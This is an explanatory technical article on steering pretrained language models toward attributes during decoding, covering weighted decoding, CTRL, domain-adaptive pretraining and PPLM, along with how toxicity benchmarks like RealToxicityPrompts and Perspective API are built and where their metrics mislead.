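# Steering pretrained language models toward chosen attributes during decoding, from PPLM to DExperts

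## Conditioning a finished language model on an attribute

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model produce text with a chosen property, called an attribute, such as a positive tone or a particular topic. Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups worked on doing this with an existing model, called the base model, without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. They steered the model during decoding, the stage at which its predictions become text. Much of the interest came from one unwanted attribute, toxicity. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found in *RealToxicityPrompts* that models trained on web text produce abusive continuations even after harmless prompts, and retraining a large model for every such fault is expensive.

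### Next-token probabilities and sampling

A language model of this kind generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it reads the prefix (the prompt plus everything generated so far) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which most of this work builds, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Much of steering relies on the fact that adding a constant c to one logit multiplies that token's probability by e^c relative to all the others.

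The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The decoder still needs a rule for picking a token at each step. Always taking the most probable one tends to produce loops, so most systems sample at random from an adjusted distribution. Temperature divides the logits by a number T before the softmax, and a T below 1 sharpens the distribution (at T = 0.5 the toy probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02). Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps two tokens in the toy example, but it keeps fewer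 where one continuation is nearly certain and more where many are plausible. Both rules remove tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, which together would otherwise be drawn often enough to derail a text. They also limit steering, because if the cut comes first, a token outside the kept set cannot appear, however well it suits the attribute.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity, one of two measures that recur in nearly every experiment, expresses how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens. If a text has two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the inverses are 2 and 8 and the perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. Researchers use perplexity as an easily computed proxy for fluency and treat high values as bad.

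A steering method that lowers perplexity may simply have made the text more repetitive. Using GPT-2 Large, Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.38 for human-written web text. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, scored 1.48, and 29% of its passages ended in a repeating phrase. Text sampled without any cut-off scored 22.73 and was often incoherent. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 came close to the human figure, at 13.13.

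Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a steered distribution q and a base distribution p it is

KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

The KL divergence of the steered model q from the base model p is zero when the two agree and grows as q puts weight on text that is rare under p. If steering moves a choice between two tokens from 50/50 to 90/10, the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). Several methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the objective they maximise, to keep the steered model close to the base model, which may also keep its text fluent.

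### From P(x) to P(x|a)

Training gives P(x), the probability of a text under the base model. The user wants P(x|a), the probability of the text given that it has attribute a. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(x|a) = P(x) · P(a|x) / P(a)

Here P(a) is the share of the base model's texts that have the attribute. It is the same for every x, so it only rescales the result, and the rule simplifies to P(x|a) ∝ P(x) · P(a|x). The base model gives P(x), and an attribute classifier estimates P(a|x), the probability that text x has the attribute. The approach is attractive because the classifier can be far smaller than the base model.

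Suppose that only three continuations of "The film was" exist, and that the user wants a positive one:

| Continuation | Base probability | Chance of being positive | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| wonderful | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

"Wonderful" has the highest classifier score but does not rank first overall, because the base model gives it a low probability. The factor P(x) keeps the output close to ordinary text, and a method that maximized only the classifier score would lose this constraint.

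The products sum to 0.30, which is P(a). For a real model nobody can compute this sum. GPT-2 has about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens. The same rule does hold one token at a time:

P(next token | prefix, a) ∝ P(next token | prefix) · P(a | prefix and next token)

This requires a sum over only the vocabulary, which is feasible. But the last factor is the probability that the text will have the attribute once it is finished, possibly many tokens later. A classifier trained on complete texts does not estimate that probability when its input is half a sentence.

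Rejection sampling draws from P(x|a) and avoids the difficulty altogether. It generates complete texts from the base model, keeps each with probability P(a|x), and discards the rest. Yang and Klein (2021) point out in *FUDGE* that this is trivial in principle but may be highly inefficient in practice. It takes 1/P(a) samples on average to get one that is kept, so if 1 text in 1,000 has the attribute, each kept text takes about 1,000 samples. Gehman and colleagues timed GPT-2 at 0.2 seconds per short continuation, and at that speed a single usable text would take more than three minutes. The average number of samples depends entirely on how rare the attribute is. If nine texts in ten already have it, each kept text takes only about 1.1 samples, and rejection sampling is hard to beat.

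### The options in 2019

Researchers could not steer the models of the time by putting "be polite" in the prompt, as users of chat assistants can now. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages only to continue text. It could answer questions about a document when the prompt contained the document and the questions, because an answer was likely to come next. But an instruction was also just text to continue, so GPT-2 could as easily follow a request for a polite reply with a second request as with the reply.

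One remedy was to include the attribute in training from the start. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, with a control code in front of every training sequence. Most of the roughly 50 codes name the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum, or Amazon reviews with a given star rating. The model therefore learns P(x|c) directly for each code c. From the opening words "A knife", it wrote a scene with a scream and a spider under the horror code, and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under the review code. A model that receives a label and predicts text of that class is called a class-conditional language model.

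CTRL gives good control, but training it took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips, and a user who wants a code not on the list has to train it again. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) adds that CTRL is less useful for specifying what *not* to write, and that its samples tend to resemble the training source the code stands for, whatever the prompt.

An approach that needs less compute is to take a finished model and continue training it on text that has the attribute. This is now usually called domain-adaptive pretraining, or DAPT, a name from *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020), though the practice is older. The paper studied classification rather than steering generation. Gururangan and colleagues continued training RoBERTa, a model used for classifying text, on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and reviews. This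 improved classification within the matching field, while training on an unrelated field mostly made results worse. Gehman and colleagues applied the idea to toxicity in GPT-2, using the non-toxic documents from a set of about 150,000 web documents.

DAPT needs no labels at generation time and does not slow decoding. However, the selected corpus differs from the original training data in more than the intended attribute, and Yang and Klein note that the attribute is hard to separate from these other differences. For example, a model tuned on positive film reviews becomes more positive but also more likely to write about films. Each new attribute may also need its own tuned copy of the model.

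Reinforcement learning can use human judgments in place of a selected corpus. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people pick the best of four continuations and trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices. They then tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to score well on the reward model, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Human raters preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. The method needed few labels, but it too changes the model's weights, and it produces a separate model for each preference.

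Reranking does not change the model's weights. The user generates several texts, scores them with the classifier and keeps the best. This is a truncated form of rejection sampling, and it too works poorly when the attribute is rare. If 1 text in 5 has the attribute, ten samples will include at least one such text 89% of the time; if 1 in 1,000 has it, the chance is 1%. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, tested reranking on GPT-2 with human judges. For topics such as religion or space, it raised the share of on-topic texts from 11.1% to only 15.8%. For sentiment, it raised the share with the right tone from 19.3% to 41.5%. They attribute the larger gain for sentiment to how often the base model already produces such sentences. Fluency ratings did not fall in either case, as one would expect, because every candidate is an ordinary sample from the base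 model.

### Early weighted decoding

The remaining option, and the direct ancestor of most later methods, was to change the scores of individual words during decoding. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, did this in a poetry generator. At each step their system computed

score(word) = score of the text so far + log P(word) + Σ weight × feature(word)

A feature might be whether a word is on a list of topical words, or the word's sentiment value. The weight was +5 for words the user asked for and −5 for words the user ruled out. Adding 5 to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e⁵, about 148. This worked well for verse, where a user can move a slider and try again. In 71% of sessions, the user rated at least one adjusted poem above the default.

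Weighted decoding was harder to tune for conversation. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) used the same formula to make a chatbot ask more questions, choose rarer words or stay closer to the other speaker's last message. Moderate weights helped, but high ones produced incoherent replies. With a bonus for question words, the bot could reply with nothing but a string of them, and with a bonus for words related to a message about coffee, it listed drinks. The safe range also differed from one example to the next, so no single setting avoided the problem. The paper compared this method with training on labelled examples, roughly the CTRL approach on a small scale. The trained version's replies stayed mostly well-formed, but it sometimes failed to learn the attribute at all, as with relatedness to the previous message, whereas weighted decoding could always force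 it.

One problem with a bonus for listed words is that a text can be about science without using any of them, and the bonus does not favor such a text. Dathathri and colleagues tested a version on GPT-2 that multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11 before sampling from the top five. It produced on-topic text 35.7% of the time, well above reranking, but the share of distinct words fell from 0.37 to 0.29, which is consistent with the model reusing listed words.

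Their sentiment test is more informative. They replaced the list with a classifier and multiplied each candidate token's probability by the classifier's estimate for the text through that token. In theory, this applies Bayes' rule token by token, but it gave no control over sentiment. Human judges found the right sentiment in 18.9% of the texts, against 19.3% for the unmodified base model, and a separate automatic classifier found it in 52.2% for both. Yang and Klein attribute the problem to the classifier factor, which in earlier weighted decoding scores the text so far rather than predicting the attribute of the completed text. That seems the most likely explanation, though sampling from only five candidates cannot have helped.

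### Where a method can act

The methods that followed differ mainly in where they intervene. Dathathri and colleagues' own method, PPLM, changes the hidden activations, the vectors that the network computes between the prefix and the logits. It needs full access to the base model's internals because it runs gradients back through them. GeDi, FUDGE, NADO and DExperts change only the next-token probabilities, and each estimates differently how well a token serves the attribute. They generally need only the base model's output scores, provided that the steering model divides text into the same tokens. Energy-based samplers score a complete draft for fluency and every attribute at once, then revise it. They don't have to guess how an unfinished sentence will end, but they are slower than methods that write from left to right.

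## How toxic continuations are counted

Most comparisons of these methods concern toxicity, and most use a test that Gehman and colleagues designed. It consists of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence beginnings from web text, and a classifier called Perspective API. The model continues each beginning several times, and the classifier scores the continuations. The figures depend heavily on details such as how many continuations the researchers draw.

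### Building the prompts

The sentences come from OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data with about 8 million web documents. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API to score sentences for toxicity from 0 to 1, then drew 25,000 from each of four equal-width bands. Without these quotas, the set would contain little toxic text, because only 2.1% of OpenWebText documents score 0.5 or more.

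They then cut each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and the second as the human continuation. Each half averaged about 12 tokens, and Perspective API scored the two separately for toxicity. At a threshold of 0.5, 21,744 prompts were toxic and 77,272 were non-toxic.

Half of the full original sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but fewer than a quarter of the prompts did, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be openings of sentences that scored as toxic. A model may well continue these prompts abusively more often than it would continue an average sentence from the web.

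### What a score means

Perspective API is a free web service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered since 2017. RealToxicityPrompts used a version that was a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the people who labelled the training comments used a looser rule, under which a comment was toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away.

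Jigsaw calibrates the scores so that, for example, about 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are toxic. A score is therefore the probability that a text is toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, stress that a text scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not more severely toxic.

A calibration is valid only for the mix of texts used to produce it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw used a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, which no real collection of text resembles. Suppose that 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, and that the toxic and harmless ones each resemble their counterparts in Jigsaw's set. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.02/0.98, so a score of 0.5 means about a 2% chance that the text is toxic, and a score of 0.9 about a 16% chance. The scores still rank texts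 by how likely they are to be toxic, but the 0.5 threshold is a convention.

### Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability

For each prompt, Gehman and colleagues generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. They summarize the scores in two ways:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

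If one prompt's three continuations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and another's score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the maxima are 0.7 and 0.4. The expected maximum toxicity is then 0.55 and the toxicity probability is 0.5, although only one of the six continuations exceeded the toxicity threshold.

The first application was to five models without any steering:

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
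|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web code | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Model size made little difference. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored almost the same as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in the table. Even CTRL with its Wikipedia control code produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the non-toxic prompts.

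### The effect of drawing 25 samples

A toxicity probability of 0.5 can sound as if half of a model's output were toxic, but the true share may be far smaller. If each continuation is toxic with chance q, independently of the others, then all k of them are harmless with chance (1 − q)^k, and

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − q)^k

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports a toxicity probability of 0.52 for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. With k = 25 samples per prompt, a q of only about 2.9% is enough to produce that score. With ten samples per prompt, the same model would score about 0.25.

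| Chance that one continuation is toxic | 5 samples | 10 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 2.9% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |

The values in the last column change little once q is high. Halving q from 20% to 10% removes half of the toxic text but lowers the score only from over 0.99 to 0.93. This matters for toxic prompts, where the unsteered models already score 0.82 or more.

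Expected maximum toxicity also grows with the number of samples. For GPT-2 writing without a prompt, it rises from 0.44 with 25 samples to 0.65 with 100.

Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prompt from PPLM, rather than 25, because each took 14 seconds to generate. Their results list PPLM's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, 0.17, next to 25-sample figures for other methods. By the formula, 0.17 from ten samples corresponds to 0.37 from 25.

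The formula is a simplification because q varies between prompts. For 1,225 prompts, each of the five unsteered models wrote at least one continuation scoring 0.9. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic, and others contained an opening quotation mark or ended in a phrase such as "full of". When q varies, the formula underestimates its average. Suppose q is 1% for half of the prompts and 10% for the rest. The average is 5.5%, but the toxicity probability over 25 samples is 0.58, which the formula converts to a q of only 3.4%. So 2.9% is the lowest average rate that fits a score of 0.52, and 0.37 is the highest 25-sample figure that fits PPLM's result.

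Classifier errors accumulate in the same way. If Perspective API wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of about 0.22.

The simplest alternative is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that score as toxic. Its expected value does not depend on k. It is the main toxicity measure in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that adds new models as they appear. HELM also reports the other two measures, but Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that it draws only five continuations per prompt, so those figures are not comparable with the 25-sample ones.

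### Checks against human readers

Three members of Gehman and colleagues' team judged 100 OpenWebText documents and found 88% agreement with Perspective API. Agreement was 80% on 100 texts written by GPT-2. With samples this small, the eight-point gap could be chance, but the correlation with the API's scores also fell from 0.83 to 0.65, which is harder to attribute to chance. Some decline was to be expected because Perspective API was trained on comments that people posted in online discussions.

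The 20-token limit can cut a word in two, and Welbl and colleagues observed that the fragment can trigger the classifier, as when a longer word is cut off after "ass". They repeated the test with continuations of up to 100 tokens and dropped any unfinished sentence at the end. Although longer texts have more room for toxic content, the toxicity probability of their 1.4-billion-parameter model on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.37. For a version trained on strictly filtered text, it fell from 0.17 to 0.04. This suggests that cut-off words and missing context accounted for much of the toxicity measured in that version by the short test. False alarms do become a larger share of high scores after detoxification.

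The procedure also misses some toxicity because the classifier scores the continuation without its prompt. Welbl and colleagues gave their human raters the example "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses". The words "in nice houses" complete an insult but are harmless alone.

Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. The raters in that study agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The instructions were unclear about how to rate sarcasm, neutral reports about war or crime, and rudeness toward hateful groups. The classifier also makes systematic errors, such as inflated scores for African-American English.

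Some experiments also used the same classifier to detoxify the model and to evaluate it. For DAPT, Gehman and colleagues used the 2% of documents with the lowest Perspective API scores as non-toxic training data, then evaluated the tuned model with Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues object to this circularity because a model that has learned the classifier's errors scores better as a result. To avoid the problem, Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier to filter their model's output.

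### Output perplexity and distinct n-grams

A method could avoid toxicity by writing nonsense, so papers usually report fluency and diversity as well. Liu and colleagues measure fluency as output perplexity, the perplexity of the generated continuations under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Unsteered GPT-2 Large scores 25.45. Gehman and colleagues instead measure how well each steered model predicts held-out web text, which does not test the text that the model itself writes.

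In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to measure the perplexity of 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. The standard 20-token continuations are therefore in the unstable range, although a scoring model that also reads the prompt has more context. Repeating the last ten tokens of every passage three times, which makes the text worse, lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 14. In a slightly larger sample, removing the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. The standard deviation around the mean of 412 was about 3,500, so a few extreme passages dominate that mean.

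Output perplexity probably also favors the base model. GPT-2 XL was trained on the same web text as GPT-2 Large and gives high probability to much the same sentences, so steered text that differs from them can score as less fluent even if a reader would find nothing wrong with it.

Diversity is usually measured by Dist-n, the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the length of the text. "The dog saw the dog" has five words, three of them different, so its Dist-1 is 0.6. Liu and colleagues compute Dist-n over the 25 continuations of each prompt, and GPT-2 Large scores 0.58 for single words and 0.85 for pairs.

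Counting distinct n-grams detects repetitive loops that score well on perplexity. But a random string of words gets a nearly perfect score, and 25 rewordings of the same thought can score well too. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) also showed, in samples of film and television subtitles, that the score drops sharply as texts get longer, so a method can raise its score simply by generating shorter texts. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) reports that most diversity measures have this bias and proposes ranking each text only against others of the same length.

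Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found some support for the word counts in newer models. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, they steered models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and had a large language model rate their output's fluency. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with human ones. The type-token ratio (Dist-1 for a single text) matched the model's ratings more closely than perplexity did.

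### Changes to the classifier

Jigsaw has repeatedly retrained the model behind Perspective API, often without telling users, so scores that papers collected at different times may not be comparable. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The number of full sentences in the highest toxicity band fell from 25,000 in 2020 to about 5,200.

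Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for the prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for one about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Another 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, with the largest changes in sentences containing compound or oddly spelled swearwords. Old and new figures can't be compared, even if the new scores are more accurate.

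When HELM was only about six months old, rescoring the outputs of its 37 models changed the toxic fraction for 13 of them, which caused 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place as its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

Scores for steering methods also changed. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 when the same text was rescored. A paper that copied older scores for its baselines and scored only its own output could therefore appear to improve on them when it hadn't. Applying a fixed correction to the older scores wouldn't solve this, because the methods' scores changed by different amounts. After rescoring, DAPT looked better relative to the other methods, and UDDIA looked worse.

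Rescoring only the continuations also skews the results. The old labels keep prompts like the one about arthropods in the toxic group, where they lower the average and make the models look safer on toxic prompts than they are. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore every text in a comparison and to publish their generations with the date of scoring.

### The closure of Perspective API

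That advice will soon be impossible to follow because Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the shutdown to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a stand-alone service.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service, and published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive doesn't include scores for new continuations, so from 2027, researchers who want to compare a new method with PPLM or DExperts will have to run another classifier on the output of both methods.

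Hartmann and colleagues describe several candidates and the drawbacks of each. Detoxify, the most used open classifier, learned from comment data that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI may change the model behind it, which repeats the old problem. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights, so a laboratory can keep an exact copy. But both take a written definition of harmful content as part of their input, and laboratories that write different definitions will measure different things. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with open weights reported alongside them.

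Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, list newer prompt sets, including RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages, PolygloToxicityPrompts, which has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, and TET, which has 2,546 English prompts selected from a million real exchanges with language models. Macocco and colleagues used TET and replaced Perspective API with a small classifier built on RoBERTa and a 32-billion-parameter language model that rated texts on a three-point scale. In a check on 200 texts, the language model's rating matched a human reader's in 172 cases and was one point off in the other 28.

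## PPLM: changing activations with a classifier's gradient

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) steers a base model by shifting its hidden activations before it generates each token. It uses the gradient of an attribute classifier to find the direction in which a small shift would raise the estimated probability of the attribute fastest. A user can change the attribute by plugging in another classifier. Dathathri and colleagues adapted the approach from a 2017 image generator and tested it on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters.

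### The stored keys and values

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network of stacked layers (24 in this version) that process each token using information from the tokens before it. Each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. To process a later token, the layer compares it with the earlier keys and averages the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Most implementations store past keys and values to avoid recomputing them at every step. Dathathri and colleagues call this store H.

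They chose H because earlier text influences future tokens only through it. A change to H therefore affects everything the model writes next, and they describe such changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". Each key or value in this version of GPT-2 has 1,024 numbers, so H for five tokens holds about 246,000 numbers that PPLM can adjust.

### How PPLM generates one token

PPLM adds a shift, ΔH, to the store. The shift starts at zero, and PPLM then works as follows:

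1. A forward pass runs the model with H + ΔH, and the attribute classifier computes log p(a|x), the log-probability that the text has attribute a.
2. A backward pass computes g, the gradient of log p(a|x) with respect to ΔH. For each number in the shift, g gives the rate at which log p(a|x) would rise if that number increased.
3. PPLM updates the shift: ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ.
4. It repeats these three operations, for 3 to 10 updates in all.
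5. A last forward pass with the shifted store gives new logits, and PPLM samples the next token from the ten most probable candidates.

In the update, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, which PPLM computes separately for each layer. The step size α sets the control strength. With γ = 1, every update has length α, however steep the classifier's score is at that point. For example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so α = 0.01 gives a step of (0.006, 0.008), which has length 0.01. The sentiment experiments used γ = 1, ten updates per token and α = 0.03, while the topic experiments used γ = 1.5, three updates and α = 0.01.

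The next token starts from the shifted store, so the changes accumulate as the text grows. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues found that the text was more fluent when PPLM changed only the entries for the five most recent tokens. For sentiment, PPLM changed the entire store.

### Two kinds of attribute classifier

The simpler classifier is a bag of words, a list of words related to a topic. It needs no training. Its score is the log of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next token:

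log p(a|x) = log( p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ) )

The score is −3.9 when the listed words have a total probability of 0.02, and −3.0 when the total is 0.05. Dathathri and colleagues took lists for seven topics from an educational website. The science list includes "atom", "fossil" and "telescope", but also everyday words such as "matter" and "scale".

Weighted decoding also raises the probability of listed words, but it does so directly, without changing the activations. Suppose, in a toy case, that a single activation h determines the logits of three possible next tokens: h for "atom", 0.8h for "proton" and −h for "sauce". At h = 0, each token has a probability of 1/3. If only "atom" is on the list, PPLM increases h because the log-probability of "atom" rises with h. At h = 1, the probabilities are 0.51 for "atom", 0.42 for "proton" and 0.07 for "sauce". "Proton" gains even though it isn't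 listed, because it depends on h in nearly the same way as "atom". If weighted decoding had multiplied the probability of "atom" until it reached 0.51, "proton" would have fallen to 0.24.

The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2. One text generated with the science list began "The issue focused" and turned to a question that had puzzled philosophers. The first word from the list, "laws", appeared well after that.

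A topic's word list should contribute only a word or two to a passage, so the topic version of PPLM divides the gradient by the largest gradient length so far instead of the current one. A gradient one-fifth as long as the largest then produces a step one-fifth as long, so PPLM changes the activations less at points where a listed word is unlikely to fit.

Attributes such as sentiment are harder to capture in a word list, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a single linear layer that predicts a label from the average of the model's final hidden states over all tokens. The layer has only about 1,000 weights per attribute. They trained the sentiment version on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, but tested it on openings unrelated to films, such as "The potato" and "The country".

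This classifier scores the text including the next token, but sampling that token is a discrete choice, so no gradient can pass through it. PPLM therefore uses a "soft" token, an average of the input vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their current probabilities. If "good" has a probability of 0.7 and "bad" 0.3, the soft token is 0.7 times the vector for "good" plus 0.3 times the vector for "bad". A small change in the probabilities changes the input smoothly, so the gradient can flow back to ΔH. The result is only an approximation, because such mixtures never occur in real text. PPLM also evaluates only one token ahead, so it can favor a promising next word that leads to a poor sentence.

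### Keeping the text fluent

If nothing limits the updates, they soon produce nonsense. The classifier was trained on real sentences, so its scores are unreliable for activations unlike those that real sentences produce. Large enough updates lead to such activations, and the classifier may then assign the attribute a very high probability even though the text is unreadable. Researchers had already found the same problem in image classifiers, which can label meaningless patterns with high confidence.

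PPLM has two safeguards. One subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the objective, so that PPLM maximizes

log p(a|x) − 0.01 · KL(p̃, p)

where p̃ is the next-token distribution with the shift and p the distribution without it. The other safeguard acts after the last update. Instead of sampling from p̃, PPLM samples from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, rescaled to sum to one:

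p(next token) ∝ p̃^w · p^(1−w)

Dathathri and colleagues found that values of w from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the shift raises the probability of one of them from one in a million to one-half. The KL divergence is then about 6.2, and the penalty about 0.06. This penalty is small compared with the 0.18 that log p(a|x) gains when the classifier's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The geometric mean has more effect. It lowers the token's probability from 50% to 20% when w = 0.9, and to 6% when w = 0.8. Dathathri and colleagues do not report results with either safeguard removed, so it is unclear how much each contributes in practice.

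The safeguards do not prevent the text from collapsing at high control strength. In texts about "The potato" under the science list, a step size of 0.0001 gave an ordinary description of the plant. At 0.01 the text mentioned researchers and genetically modified crops, and at 0.04 it was about electrons and chemical bonds. At 0.05 it degenerated into repeating the word "experiment". Other samples about the potato collapsed at 0.03, so the safe limit varies between texts, as See and colleagues had found for weighted decoding.

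Dathathri and colleagues could often prevent the collapse by stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens. By then the text has a topic, and the base model tends to stay on it. Lowering α also helps, but unusual combinations of prompt and topic need a higher value. They doubled or tripled α to connect pizza with space, and one result was a restaurant notice about "two additional space spaces".

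### How much the gradients and the reranking contributed

The full method also includes reranking. PPLM generates ten texts, discards those with low n-gram diversity, and keeps the ones that the attribute classifier scores highest. Dathathri and colleagues tested the gradients and the reranking separately and together. Human annotators judged whether the texts matched the attribute and rated their fluency from 1 to 5:

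| Method | Topic match | Fluency, topic texts | Sentiment match | Fluency, sentiment texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all of the improvement came from the gradients, which made the text slightly less fluent. For sentiment, however, reranking ordinary GPT-2 samples gave about the same accuracy as gradients alone, with far more fluent text. Reranking probably needed no more computation either, since ten gradient updates per token take at least as much computation as generating ten plain samples.

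For sentiment, reranking and gradient updates added 22.2 and 20.3 percentage points separately, but 54.4 together. The gradient updates make texts with the target sentiment more common, so the reranker has better candidates to choose from. Reranking also recovered some of the lost fluency, raising the rating from 2.79 to 3.29, perhaps because the diversity filter removed repetitive texts.

The topic experiment was less favorable to reranking because it kept the best three of every ten texts, whereas the sentiment experiment kept only the best one. At a match rate of 11.1%, ten plain samples contain 1.1 on-topic texts on average. If every sample has the same independent chance of matching, a perfect ranking would have reached only about 36% when keeping three texts and 69% when keeping one. The actual result of 15.8% is well below both, so the word-list score also ranked finished texts poorly.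 The sentiment classifier was far from perfect too, since choosing the right one of ten plain samples could have given 88% accuracy instead of 41.5%.

Results were also mixed for a third attribute, the style of clickbait headlines. Plain GPT-2 matched this style 36.3% of the time. Gradients alone lowered the rate to 33.3%, while reranking alone raised it to 48.9%, and adding gradients to reranking raised it to 60.7%. Gradients are therefore unreliable on their own with this type of classifier.

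Perplexity did not reflect the largest drop in fluency. Sentiment texts generated with gradients alone had a perplexity of 41.8, slightly better than plain GPT-2's 42.1, but human raters scored their fluency 0.75 points lower.

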